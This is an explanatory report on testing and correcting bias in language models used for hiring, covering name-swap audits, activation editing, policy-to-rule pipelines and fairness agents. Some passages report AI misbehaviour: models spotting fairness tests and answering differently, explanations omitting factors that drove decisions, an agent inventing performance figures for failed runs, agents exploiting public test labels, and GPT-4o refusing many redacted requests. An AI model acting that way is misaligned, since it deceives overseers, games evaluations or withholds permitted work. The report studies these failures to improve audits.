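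A language model's answers also depend on the prompt, which an employer can rewrite at any time without retraining the model. Thousands of organisations may use the same model with different prompts for different jobs, so a test of one use reveals little about the others.

### How to run a name-swap test

A name-swap test is a paired test in which only the applicant's name changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports one on 14 models. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each profile in 24,024 pairs, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name per pair. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1% of the total. If names had no effect, the 1,396 pairs with different answers would split about evenly,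 and chance would rarely produce a difference above 75.

As in any paired test, each group needs many names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used 12 male and 12 female Japanese names. Every group's names must also appear on the same résumés. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale only because the groups had different applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

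The auditor should repeat each request, even when the model's randomness setting is zero. Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced all names with one placeholder, which made the "male" and "female" prompts identical. The scores still differed in 17% of pairs.

Chen and Xiao found that models forced to choose between two résumés mostly picked the one shown first. The forced choices also produced an apparent disparity against minority applicants (a selection-rate ratio of 0.39), which disappeared once the researchers allowed ties. Auditors should therefore show every pair in both orders and permit ties.

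Ties are hard to interpret because a model may give them when it recognizes a fairness test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank résumés, the models tied every set that differed only in the names, and also every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Asked what these requests were for, the models described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers then disguised the test by having the models rank candidates of different quality and rotating the names among them. Only 2% of answers identified this version as a fairness test.

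An audit of a model that screens résumés should use the same prompt, job description and cut-off as live use, and should include some borderline résumés. Most of the models in Chen and Xiao's study shortlisted every candidate, so no gap in selection rates between groups could appear. The auditor can check the method by adding a known disparity and measuring it. Vohra and Ravikiran added a gap of 0.50 rank positions and measured 0.48, but they could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less.

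### What recent tests found

In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can match résumés to jobs. *Invisible Filters* (2025) summarizes their result as showing that the models disadvantaged Black and female names. Later tests of models that write answers had more mixed results.

Two of these tests used cues beyond names. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on their Singapore résumés. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that differed in names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details of real companies to the prompt.

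| Study | Models and material | Size and direction of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | White names favoured by 2.1 percentage points, men by 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models from 2024 to 2026 | Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most favoured women, by up to 5.8 points |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models, with company details | Black and female candidates favoured by up to 12 points |
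| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Five models, 60 résumés in Japanese | Women favoured by 0.16 on a ten-point scale |
| Keita and colleagues | Five models, 29,808 versions of résumés | Men's estimated salaries higher by 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | 18 models, 4,100 résumés without names | Chinese men ranked highest, and Indian and Malay women lowest. The best and worst groups were 6 to 7 points apart |
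| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and three others, 40,726 requests | No gap that survived correction for multiple tests |

Part of the disagreement comes from the models' age. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the newest models and found a gap of only 0.2 percentage points between Black and White names in hiring shortlists (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2). But they used short prompts and only 12 basic résumés. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gap with simple prompts, so the newer result doesn't show that the gap would stay small if the prompts included company details.

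The direction of the gap also depends on the task. Models often favour women for interviews but men for pay, and *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that pay estimates favoured men. In Keita and colleagues' study, wording explains part of the salary gap, because the male versions had adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions had ones such as "empathetic". The name, title and pronouns accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap where their effect was large enough to detect.

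Test results also depend on which cue signals a user's demographic group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared cues in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. Names produced little average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced differences, though not always in the same direction. A model that passes a name-swap test may therefore still show bias in response to other cues.

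An average can also hide changes in individual decisions. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points overall, but its answers differed within 15% of pairs. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly a million résumé summaries and found that the facts stayed stable while the evaluative wording sometimes changed with the name. In a hiring simulation, these changes helped and hurt candidates about equally, so an audit of averages could miss them. Auditors should report how many pairs receive different answers as well as the net gap.

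Most of these gaps would not violate the four-fifths rule by themselves. For example, selection rates of 0.50 and 0.47 give an impact ratio of 0.94. But a model that changes its answer because of a name still raises the problem of disparate treatment, whichever group benefits.

### Instructions and name removal

The easiest correction is to tell the model to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a simple prompt, the gap between groups was close to zero. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 6 to 9 points.

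Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, but none of its written explanations mentioned race or sex.

Later studies also found that instructions do not reliably reduce bias. Hoffstedde and colleagues told five models in Japanese to disregard names and gender, and the average gap barely changed. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested two corrective prompts, and neither consistently reduced bias. Tan and colleagues asked models to explain their decisions, which helped some models and made others worse.

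The two versions of each résumé in Hoffstedde and colleagues' study differed only in the name, so removing names was bound to eliminate nearly all of the gap. Real résumés contain other cues. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured people from two historically Black colleges over people from Georgetown and Emory.

A model that can identify a person's group doesn't necessarily use that information. Chen and Xiao's models recognized ethnic background easily, but any common effect on their suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. Removing names is therefore still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and removes one cause of unequal treatment. But the employer should test the redacted system first, because GPT-4o refused 42% of Hoffstedde and colleagues' requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

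### Further training and internal edits

Developers can also train a model further to change its behaviour. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. They suggest that further training explains this change, which is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not compare a model before and after such training. If the explanation is right, the reversal in GPT-4o-mini shows that training can overcorrect.

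Karvonen and Marks instead edited the model's internal representation of race and sex while it read each résumé. At every layer, a language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an activation. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on synthetic texts about people from two groups, and calculate the average activation for each group, r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u that represents the difference between the groups.
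3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u). The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the race direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), the midpoint along it is b = 2, and an applicant's activation is v = (3, 4). Then v·u is 5, which is 3 above the midpoint. Subtracting 3u from v gives (1.2, 1.6), whose position along u is 2. Correcting every applicant's activation this way gives them all the same position along the race direction and leaves the rest of each activation unchanged.

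The edit reduced gaps to below 1 percentage point in most tests and below 2.5 in all of them. It also worked on the college cue, even though the researchers had found the race direction using different texts. General ability fell slightly, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropping by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Gemma-3 12B had the largest drop.

Editing the model is the most promising correction, but the evidence is thin. Karvonen and Marks tested their edit on four open models, two races and two sexes, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. They report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which used a different editing method, cut bias by about half and did not carry over well to new prompts. No one else appears to have replicated Karvonen and Marks's results yet. An employer also can't edit a closed model that it reaches only through the developer's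 interface, so the developer would have to offer the edit as an option.

### What developers' own tests measure

Developers publish their safety tests in reports called system cards. The bias section of one Anthropic card covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists one bias test, on "first-person fairness", a type of test that checks whether ChatGPT responds differently to users with different names. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes a study of this kind covering 66 tasks. But in hiring, the user is the recruiter, and the person at risk is the applicant described in the text. Neither card's bias section lists a test in which the model scores applicants.

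BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about short scenarios. For example, a scenario might describe a man and a woman applying for an engineering job, followed by the question of who is bad at maths. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can learn to give that answer and still score identical résumés differently, because a scoring task contains no question that exposes the stereotype. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) see little reason to treat a strong result on such a benchmark as evidence of fairness. Keita and colleagues cite a study by Sorokovikova and colleagues in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers but pronounced in advice on salary negotiations.

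### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

Anthis and colleagues argue that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair, because the usual criteria depend on a particular task and population. One such criterion, fairness through unawareness, fails because language is full of information about people. In their example, a text says that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" hides Alice's origin but also removes the reason the trip was easy.

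The same model can satisfy a group fairness criterion in one setting and fail it in another. Suppose a model selects everyone with a degree. At one employer, half of each group's applicants have degrees, so the model satisfies demographic parity. At another, 60% of group A and 30% of group B have degrees, so the model selects group B at half the rate of group A, an impact ratio of 0.50. Equalized odds also requires a correct label for each case, and many uses, such as writing a bedtime story, have none. A developer would have to choose the criterion, the groups and the labels separately for every use.

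Anthis and colleagues conclude that a language model cannot be fair by even one non-trivial measure. This is convincing for a model across all its uses, but an employer can still test one use. Once the employer fixes the prompt, the applicants and the decision, it can apply the equal opportunity measure to a language model as it would to any other classifier. Anthis and colleagues accept this more limited goal and recommend assessing fairness in particular contexts, holding developers responsible for their part, and involving affected people in repeated rounds of design and evaluation.

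In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues divide this work between the companies that provide models and those that deploy them. They argue that providers should disclose whom they supply and support research into how development choices affect fairness. Deployers, who are closer to the people affected, should share information about their users and test the system where it is used. They prefer these duties to a fixed rule on outputs, such as an 80% ratio between groups, because providers don't know every use in advance.

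That division makes sense for unexpected uses, but hiring is an obvious use. A provider can run name-swap tests on realistic hiring prompts before release. If the model is closed, only the provider can change its weights or edit its activations, so an employer that finds a gap may only be able to change the prompt or switch models.

Some uses also require a model to recognize real differences between groups. If an employer asks whether a minimum height for warehouse staff could disadvantage women, a useful answer has to mention that women are shorter on average. Medical advice may depend on whether a patient could be pregnant. A test that counted every difference in answers as bias would penalize correct answers, so Tonneau and colleagues limited their test to questions where race and sex should make no difference.

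A model might apply a group average to an individual, for instance by assuming that a particular woman can't reach a high shelf. An employer can reduce that risk by letting the model use group information when it reviews a hiring rule but not when it scores a person. Editing the model's internals to remove its representation of sex might make its answer about the height rule worse, so the employer should apply that edit only while the model scores applicants.

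## Systems that read a written fairness policy and enforce it

So far, people have had to turn the fairness policy into a requirement, find the right columns in the data and run the tests. *An End-To-End Machine Learning Pipeline That Ensures Fairness Policies*, by Shaikh, Vishwakarma and colleagues at IBM (2017), describes a design for software that would do all of this, but reports no experiment. The problem that motivated the design remains. The people who collect the data, prepare the features, write the algorithm and use the results often work for different organisations, so nobody may be checking the whole process.

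### The IBM proposal

The system's inputs are a model, one or more policy documents and, if there is one, a schema, which lists the fields in the data. It has five steps:

1. Software finds the sentences about fairness and data use, and picks out the terms they restrict, such as "gender".
2. It matches each term to a field in the data, so that "gender" leads to a column called "sex".
3. It stores each rule in a structured format. Shaikh and colleagues favour XACML, a standard language for rules about who may access which data, and would extend it to cover fairness.
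4. While developers build the model and while it is in use, the software alerts the user if the model takes a restricted field as an input. It also tests for bias by changing the sensitive field and checking whether the decision changes.
5. It records which fields the model accessed, when, and the result of the fairness test. The log sits in storage that nobody can alter later, such as a blockchain.

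The main example is a court ruling on COMPAS. A Wisconsin court had used a COMPAS score in sentencing a defendant named Loomis, who argued that this violated due process, partly because the software took gender into account. Shaikh and colleagues quote one sentence of the ruling and expect their system to identify gender from it as a sensitive field, but that sentence only states the question before the court. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in 2016 and found that using gender made the scores more accurate, so a system that extracted "do not use gender" from the ruling would have enforced an argument the court rejected.

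Matching policy terms to the model's inputs can be easy or hard, depending on the data and on what the developer discloses. Shaikh and colleagues distinguish four cases. In the "known inputs" case, the developer lists the fields the model uses, even if nobody can see how it uses them.

| | Known inputs | Unknown inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured data, such as a table of applicants | The software matches field names directly or through synonyms. | The user lists the fields. Otherwise the software assumes that the model uses all of them. |
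| Unstructured data, such as text or images | The software maps policy terms and model inputs to a shared dictionary of concepts, because the wording rarely matches. | A person reads the model's documentation and lists what the model extracts from the data. |

Assuming that a model uses every field is cautious but causes false alarms. For example, an employer that keeps applicants' sex in the table only for audits would get an alert about every model. When a model's inputs and structure are both unknown, the check depends on a person who may also be responsible for any violation. This is the case for a language model that reads whole résumés, because it has no list of inputs to compare with the policy.

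### Why "do not use gender" is easier to check

Software can check the rule "The model must not use gender" just by looking for the gender field among the model's inputs. Checking the rule "The model must not be biased by gender" requires a fairness criterion, a tolerance, a record of each applicant's gender and enough applicants to measure a gap. If the criterion concerns errors, the check also requires knowing who was qualified.

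The test Shaikh and colleagues propose for the second rule covers only one of the rule's meanings. The screening model has an impact ratio of 0.56 but would still pass, as it would in a paired test with names, because it never receives the group column.

Enforcing the first rule can prevent anyone from checking the second. Software that stores "do not use gender" as a ban on reading the gender column will block the bias test, which needs that column. The stored rule therefore has to specify who may read a field and for what purpose, so that the tester can read the gender column while the model cannot.

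### From policy text to structured rules

Language models have made the first step of the IBM design much more practical. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, built a pipeline that converts policy documents into rules:

1. Software splits the document into paragraphs and keeps the citation for each one.
2. An optional filter selects passages that probably contain a duty, based on signs such as words of obligation, exceptions and deadlines.
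3. A language model turns each passage into one or more rules with fixed fields. These include who must act, in what context, what harm the rule addresses, the requirement itself, its conditions and its exceptions.
4. A language model checks the rules for problems such as a missing scope, and another repairs them with as few changes as possible.
5. Optional checks follow. A logic solver looks for rules that require and forbid the same thing, and a paraphrasing test shows whether small changes in the passage produce a different rule.
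6. Software merges duplicates. A language model then marks each rule as testable or not, and suggests what evidence could show compliance.

The researchers compared the output with rules that human annotators wrote from the same documents. Coverage in the table is the share of relevant passages for which the pipeline produced at least one rule. Similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how well the fields' contents match.

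| Document | Coverage | Similarity | Rules marked testable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 55% | 0.24 | 33% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US, voluntary) | 71% | 0.26 | 44% |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health privacy law) | 76% | 0.26 | 86% |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 75% | 0.30 | 75% |

Datla and colleagues' conclusion that the rules closely match the human ones is fair for finding the right passages but not for the content of the rules. Some of the low similarity may come from different wording, although a language model scored most fields and should have recognized paraphrases. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, checking and repair raised the overall similarity only from 0.36 to 0.39. The field for the requirement itself, which matters most, reached 0.56. With the older GPT-4o-mini, repair lowered that field's similarity from 0.40 to 0.27.

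Merging duplicate rules can also remove a duty. The AI Act's original exception for bias checks required providers to verify that other data would not suffice, and separately to record why they needed sensitive data. The pipeline merged these duties into one rule. A provider could then write a justification without checking any alternative, and the software might mark both duties as met. The EU has since replaced that exception, so anyone still using the extracted rule would be enforcing outdated law.

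The pipeline cost about $20 for the four documents and took between half an hour and three hours for each, while experienced annotators need five to eight minutes per rule. An employer could reasonably use it to write a first draft, then have a lawyer compare every rule with the original text.

Datla and colleagues also tested whether extracted rules change a system's behaviour. They gave an assistant three rules from the HIPAA document and sent it 60 prompts, many written to disguise a forbidden request. The share of answers that broke a rule fell from 34% to 5%. But the language model that judged the answers used the same extracted rules, so any error in extracting them from the law would have affected both the assistant and the judge. The rules also concerned privacy, which a single answer can violate, whereas a gap between groups appears only across many decisions.

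### Why pasting the policy into a prompt falls short

Many organisations skip structured rules and put the policy text directly into a language model's prompt. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) argues that such text leaves too many cases undecided. For example, a ban on hate speech may not specify how to treat quoted insults or words that a group has reclaimed. Models also wrongly flag many harmless posts that mention minorities.

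Their system, LEDGER, keeps the policy and the model unchanged but adds a short list of rules that it learns from 240 to 480 labelled examples. Within each section of the policy, the model checks exceptions before violations. Every rule includes a description of when it does not apply, and the model cites the rule behind each decision. The software can then count how many errors a rule corrects and how many correct decisions it spoils:

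change in accuracy = (errors fixed − correct decisions broken) / all examples

Suppose the policy alone gives the right answer in 300 of 400 examples. If new rules fix 40 of the 100 errors but turn 16 correct decisions into errors, accuracy rises by 24/400, or 6 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the original errors would have expected a gain of 10 points.

Badhe and Tiwari tested LEDGER on two sets of offensive posts and one of unfair contract terms. LEDGER raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each category equal weight, by 4.2 to 11.1 points. It also cut the rate of false alarms on content about particular groups or topics by up to 24.1 percentage points. None of the tasks involved hiring, but the approach would suit an employer that has a file of disputed cases. Whoever labels those cases decides what the policy means in practice.

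### Policies as causal constraints

Some policies restrict how a characteristic may affect a decision. An employer might accept that sex affects interview rates through differences in relevant experience, but not in any other way. Zanna (2025), in *Safe and Explainable Machine Learning for High-Impact Decisions*, plans a system that would translate such policies into constraints on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. A parser would look for phrases such as "not use" and "only through". A second module would build the graph, and a third would change the data, the training or the decisions until the model met the constraints. If this reduced accuracy too much, the system would report the trade-off. The paper summarizes thesis work and gives no results for this system.

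Suppose the screening score rises by 0.04 for each year of relevant experience and falls by 0.06 for each year of employment gap. If members of group B average one year less experience and half a year more of employment gaps, their average score is 0.04 lower because of experience and 0.03 lower because of gaps.

| Policy | What has to change |
| --- | --- |
| "No direct use of group membership" | Nothing, because the model doesn't read the group column |
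| "Group membership may affect the score only through experience" | The 0.03 that comes from employment gaps |
| "Group membership may not affect the score in any way" | The whole 0.07 |

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) points out that this approach leaves institutions to decide which paths are acceptable, which can be hard even in a small example. If half of group B's missing year of experience resulted from employment gaps, 0.02 of the difference passes through both gaps and experience, and the second policy doesn't settle whether to remove it. *PopResume* (2026), which applies the idea to language models that screen résumés, separates job-relevant qualifications from demographic proxies. Because the two can influence each other, it calculates each effect in both orders and averages the results. This is a reasonable convention, but a court might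 divide the effect differently.

The data may not be enough to calculate the effect of a path. For policies with exceptions for business necessity, *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) sometimes has to assume that people would keep their rank if their group were different. For example, an applicant with more experience than 80% of comparable people in group B would, if they were in group A, have more experience than 80% of comparable people there. Nobody can test this assumption, because nobody observes the same applicant in both groups.

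*Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* (2026) examines how a constraint can also hold on average while the model treats smaller groups unfairly. If being in group B lowers women's scores by 0.05 and raises the scores of an equal number of men by 0.05, the average effect is zero.

The graph itself is another source of error. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (Zanna and Sano, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether one variable causes another, and statistics to choose which pairs to ask about. On artificial data with 15 variables and 28 known arrows, the method proposed 17 arrows on average. Of these, 79% were right, but the method found only 46% of the true arrows. It found the true direct arrows from sex and race to income, while two simpler methods that also relied on a language model added a false arrow from age to income.

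These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers reported the best settings from each series of trials, which they could identify only by knowing the true graph. An employer wouldn't know it. If half the arrows are missing from the inferred graph, a constraint that removes every forbidden path in it can still leave much of the actual influence in place. Zanna and Sano warn users to check inferred arrows against expert knowledge before drawing conclusions about discrimination.

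### One sentence, from policy to action

Suppose the employer's policy reads, "The screening tool must not disadvantage any group unless a job requirement explains the difference." Software could produce a plausible result at every step of reading and enforcing this policy, but each step requires a decision that the wording doesn't settle.

| Step | What the software could produce | What a person must decide |
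| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | The employer must ensure that the tool does not disadvantage any group. Exception: a job requirement explains the difference. | Whether "tool" includes the knock-out question about weekend work, and who has to prove the exception |
| Fields | "Group" is the column "group_code", and the outcome is "model_decision". | Which characteristics count, and whether recruiters' overrides count too |
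| Test | The gap in true positive rates is at most 0.05. | The criterion, the tolerance and the source of the "qualified" label |
| Exception | The software compares the groups' qualifications. | Whether the test already allows for job requirements |
| Result | The gap is 0.10, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.18, so the result is "undecided". | Whether the model stays in use while the analyst collects more data |
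| Action | The software sends an alert, blocks the model or retrains it. | Who may authorise each action, and what happens to applicants whom the model has already rejected |

The software can easily apply the exception twice. True positive rates compare only qualified people, so the test already allows for differences in qualification. If the software then excused the gap of 0.10 because a smaller share of group B is qualified, it would be allowing for the same difference a second time. Under demographic parity, the software would need the exception, because part of the gap in selection rates comes from the different base rates.

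The action needs the most caution. Software whose only goal is to close the gap could lower group B's threshold, despite the legal risk. Having recruiters read the applications after a fail, as the specification requires, is a safer default.

### FairAgent

Newer systems build the model as well as checking it. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a web application for people without technical training. The user uploads a table, software summarizes it, and a language model suggests which column to predict and which characteristics to protect. FairAgent then cleans the data, trains an ordinary model for comparison, and trains a second model with a fairness method such as reweighing or adversarial debiasing. It adjusts the settings until the gap between groups is close to the user's limit. The user can override the suggested columns, fairness measure and method.

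The researchers tested FairAgent on census income data and on a dataset of about 27,000 law students. They set a limit of 0.05, with a margin of 0.01, on the gap in either demographic parity or equalized odds. Across five language models and two training methods, all 40 resulting gaps were below 0.06, but 23 were above 0.05. FairAgent aims for a gap near the limit, whereas the limit in the employer's specification is a maximum. A user who needs a gap of at most 0.05 would therefore need to enter a lower number.

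Accuracy was between 82% and 85% on the income data. On the law school data it was about 90%, except for one model that reached only 72.5%. With one of the two training methods, the choice of language model made almost no difference. For example, accuracy on the income data with demographic parity was between 84.2% and 84.4% for all five language models. This suggests that accuracy depended mostly on the conventional training software. Relying on that software is sensible, since Li and colleagues found that conventional methods beat prompting on tabular data.

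The researchers specified the fairness measure and the limit themselves, so the tests don't show whether FairAgent would choose the right protected characteristic or criterion for a particular employer. They also didn't test whether it can read a policy. They say FairAgent reduces development time and the need for expertise, but they report no trial with users.

### Agents that write their own code

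A machine learning engineering agent has more freedom than FairAgent, which chooses from a menu of methods. The agent receives data and an instruction in ordinary language, writes and runs a program that trains a model, and keeps revising the program to improve its results. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tested whether such agents follow fairness instructions.

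The task was to detect skin cancer equally well on light and dark skin. The agents trained their models on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of more than 17,000 images with skin tone labels. The researchers tested the models on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured performance by AUC and unfairness by the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among skin tone groups.

They compared two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, with four instructions of increasing detail:

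1. The basic instruction came from an imaginary dermatologist who wanted a model to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign.
2. The second added "Be fair towards skin tone."
3. The third asked for the smallest possible AUC gap between light and dark skin without harming overall performance.
4. The fourth also suggested methods, such as filtering the images or giving groups different weights.

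Each agent ran seven times with each instruction, for 56 runs. A run could include up to 20 steps of at most an hour each. The language models were already old when the study was done. AIDE used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, and MLZero used GPT-4.1.

More detailed instructions led to more fairness code, especially from AIDE:

| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | No fairness measurement or correction | About half the programs used skin tone as an input, with no correction. |
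| "Be fair" | No fairness measurement or correction | Programs used skin tone as an input and reweighted the classes, but not the skin tones. |
| AUC gap | 3 of 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it. | Much the same, but two programs also reported AUC by group. |
| Suggested methods | All 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it. | 2 of 7 gave skin tone groups different weights. |

The extra code did not make the models reliably fairer. For the darkest skin, AUC was often close to 0.5, which is barely better than guessing. Reweighting can't supply information that the model has failed to learn. The agents may also have discarded fairer programs they found earlier, because such agents normally keep the program with the best predictive performance.

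Three pipelines written by specialists did better on both measures. The specialists chose among versions of a model using overall AUC and the gap together. The fairest pipeline also used a training dataset cleaned of duplicate and noisy images. A panel of three dermatologists who classified the test images scored at least 10 percentage points higher in AUC than any of the agents' pipelines.

The most worrying result was that the agent wrote final reports with invented performance figures for runs that ended without a single working pipeline. Richter and colleagues traced these failures to a fault in how AIDE launched programs and repaired it, but a dermatologist who read only the report would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

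This is a small study of one difficult image task, and the specialists' pipelines set a high standard. An agent might do better on a table of job applicants, where conventional methods work well. The leading models of late 2026 also write much better code than GPT-4.1, so they should produce fewer broken programs, but it is unknown whether they would produce fairer models. Richter and colleagues plan to test frontier models, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

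### Related tests with somewhat newer models

In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models, including GPT-5 Mini, to write programs that predict outcomes such as creditworthiness or job performance. The prompt listed the available columns and let the models use any of them. The programs used sensitive columns such as race, sex and age as inputs in about 88% of cases. The models could recognize irrelevant columns. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used only 11% of columns such as favourite colour, but 89% of the sensitive ones. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, no program used a sensitive column to measure or correct bias.

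Using such a column doesn't prove that a model's decisions are unequal. But a US employer that hired with one of these programs could be basing decisions on race or sex without knowing it.

Telling agents to be fair may not make the code they write fairer. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 343 programming tasks, such as deciding who is suitable for a job. It counted a program as biased if its answer changed when only a sensitive characteristic changed. When several agents shared the work in roles such as architect, developer and tester, adding fairness instructions to every role made the programs worse. The researchers suggest that each agent may have left the problem to the others.

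A separate monitor worked better. Before the developer agent writes any code, the monitor classifies each characteristic as required if the task description clearly requires it, and as restricted otherwise. Afterwards it checks the program and has violations corrected. This reduced bias by 65.1% compared with a developer agent alone. Correctness rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but this partly reflects the same improvement, because programs also score higher on correctness when they leave out sensitive characteristics. The monitor doesn't deal with proxies.

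Results can also vary from run to run. *LLM-based Code Evaluation for Fairness* reports that agents' models had similar accuracy across runs but widely different disparate impact. In some runs, the agent's reasoning included a correction that its code left out.

### Failures that a clean report can hide

A system can apply the right formula to the wrong field. Suppose group A has 1,000 applicants and group B has 500, and after the interviews recruiters hire 30 people from group A and 15 from group B. Both groups have a hiring rate of 3%. If the software maps "selected" to the column "hired", it will report an impact ratio of 1, although the screening model's ratio is 0.56.

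The relevant characteristic may not be recorded in any database field. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulated loan-servicing agent that inferred customers' sex and used it in its decisions. At equal risk, the inference multiplied the odds of an adverse action by about 1.4. Checking the database would not have revealed this, because the lender held no record of sex. The audit found the effect by taking the inferred sex from the agent's written reasoning. This method only works if the reasoning includes the inference. In the résumé tests, Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned race or sex, even when these characteristics affected its decisions.

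Software may also select a fairness criterion without notifying anyone. Zanna's planned system would turn "ensure equal opportunity for all groups" into equal true positive rates. That is the technical meaning of "equal opportunity", but a personnel department that writes the phrase probably means something much broader. The report would then list the model as passing a test that nobody at the company had chosen.

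An unalterable log proves that nobody changed an entry later, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. An analyst can export the data and train a model elsewhere without leaving a record of the training, or copy the sex column under the name "x12" so that the record looks harmless. The log is most useful for showing how many models the employer tested before one passed, which helps to detect a lucky or manipulated result. Shaikh and colleagues want the logs to be publicly accessible, so the logs should contain only totals. EU law also requires organisations to delete data such as an applicant's race after a bias check, and nobody could delete it from a blockchain.

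### Acceptance tests

An employer should test such a system on cases with known answers before relying on it. The tests below are a proposal, and their numbers fit the screening example.

| What to test | How | Result required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Use 50 sentences that two lawyers have already turned into rules. Include exceptions, repealed clauses, questions before a court, and both "may" and "must". | No invented or missing prohibitions |
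| Finding fields | Rename the columns and add a decoy, such as "race_result" for applicants who run marathons. | The correct field or a request for help |
| Unstated choices | Supply only the sentence "The screening tool must not disadvantage any group." | The system asks for a criterion and a tolerance before testing. |
| Detecting gaps | Supply 4,000 graded applicants and two models that never read the group column, with true positive rate gaps of 0 and 0.15. | A fail for the second model and no fail for the first |
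| Reporting | Make the training program crash. | A report that no model exists, with no performance figures |
| Acting | Simulate a failed fairness test. | The system suspends the model, notifies the person responsible and leaves group thresholds alone. |
| Logging | Run one training job outside the system and one with a renamed group column. | Other controls, such as limits on data exports, catch what the log misses. |
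| Policy changes | Lower the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.03. | Only the rules that depend on it change, and the old version stays available. |

The planted gap has to be large enough to give a clear answer. With 4,000 applicants, the margin of error is about 0.05, so a gap of 0.15 will nearly always produce an interval entirely above the tolerance. A gap of 0.10 would be a poor test because the system would correctly return "undecided" about half the time.

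One successful run is weak evidence, since a language model can give different answers to the same request. If a system passes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Seven clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%, and 20 with a rate of up to 14%. Bringing the limit below 5% takes 59 clean runs. Running the tests that many times is practical for reading and mapping, which take seconds, but takes a lot of compute for an agent that trains models for hours.

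The employer should keep the test cases hidden from any agent that builds models. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen team that compared fairness methods) in which users pressed agents to raise a visible score. The 13 agents exploited the public test labels in 403 runs, and stronger models did this more often. Explicitly telling the agents not to use the labels mostly stopped this, so the employer should do that too.

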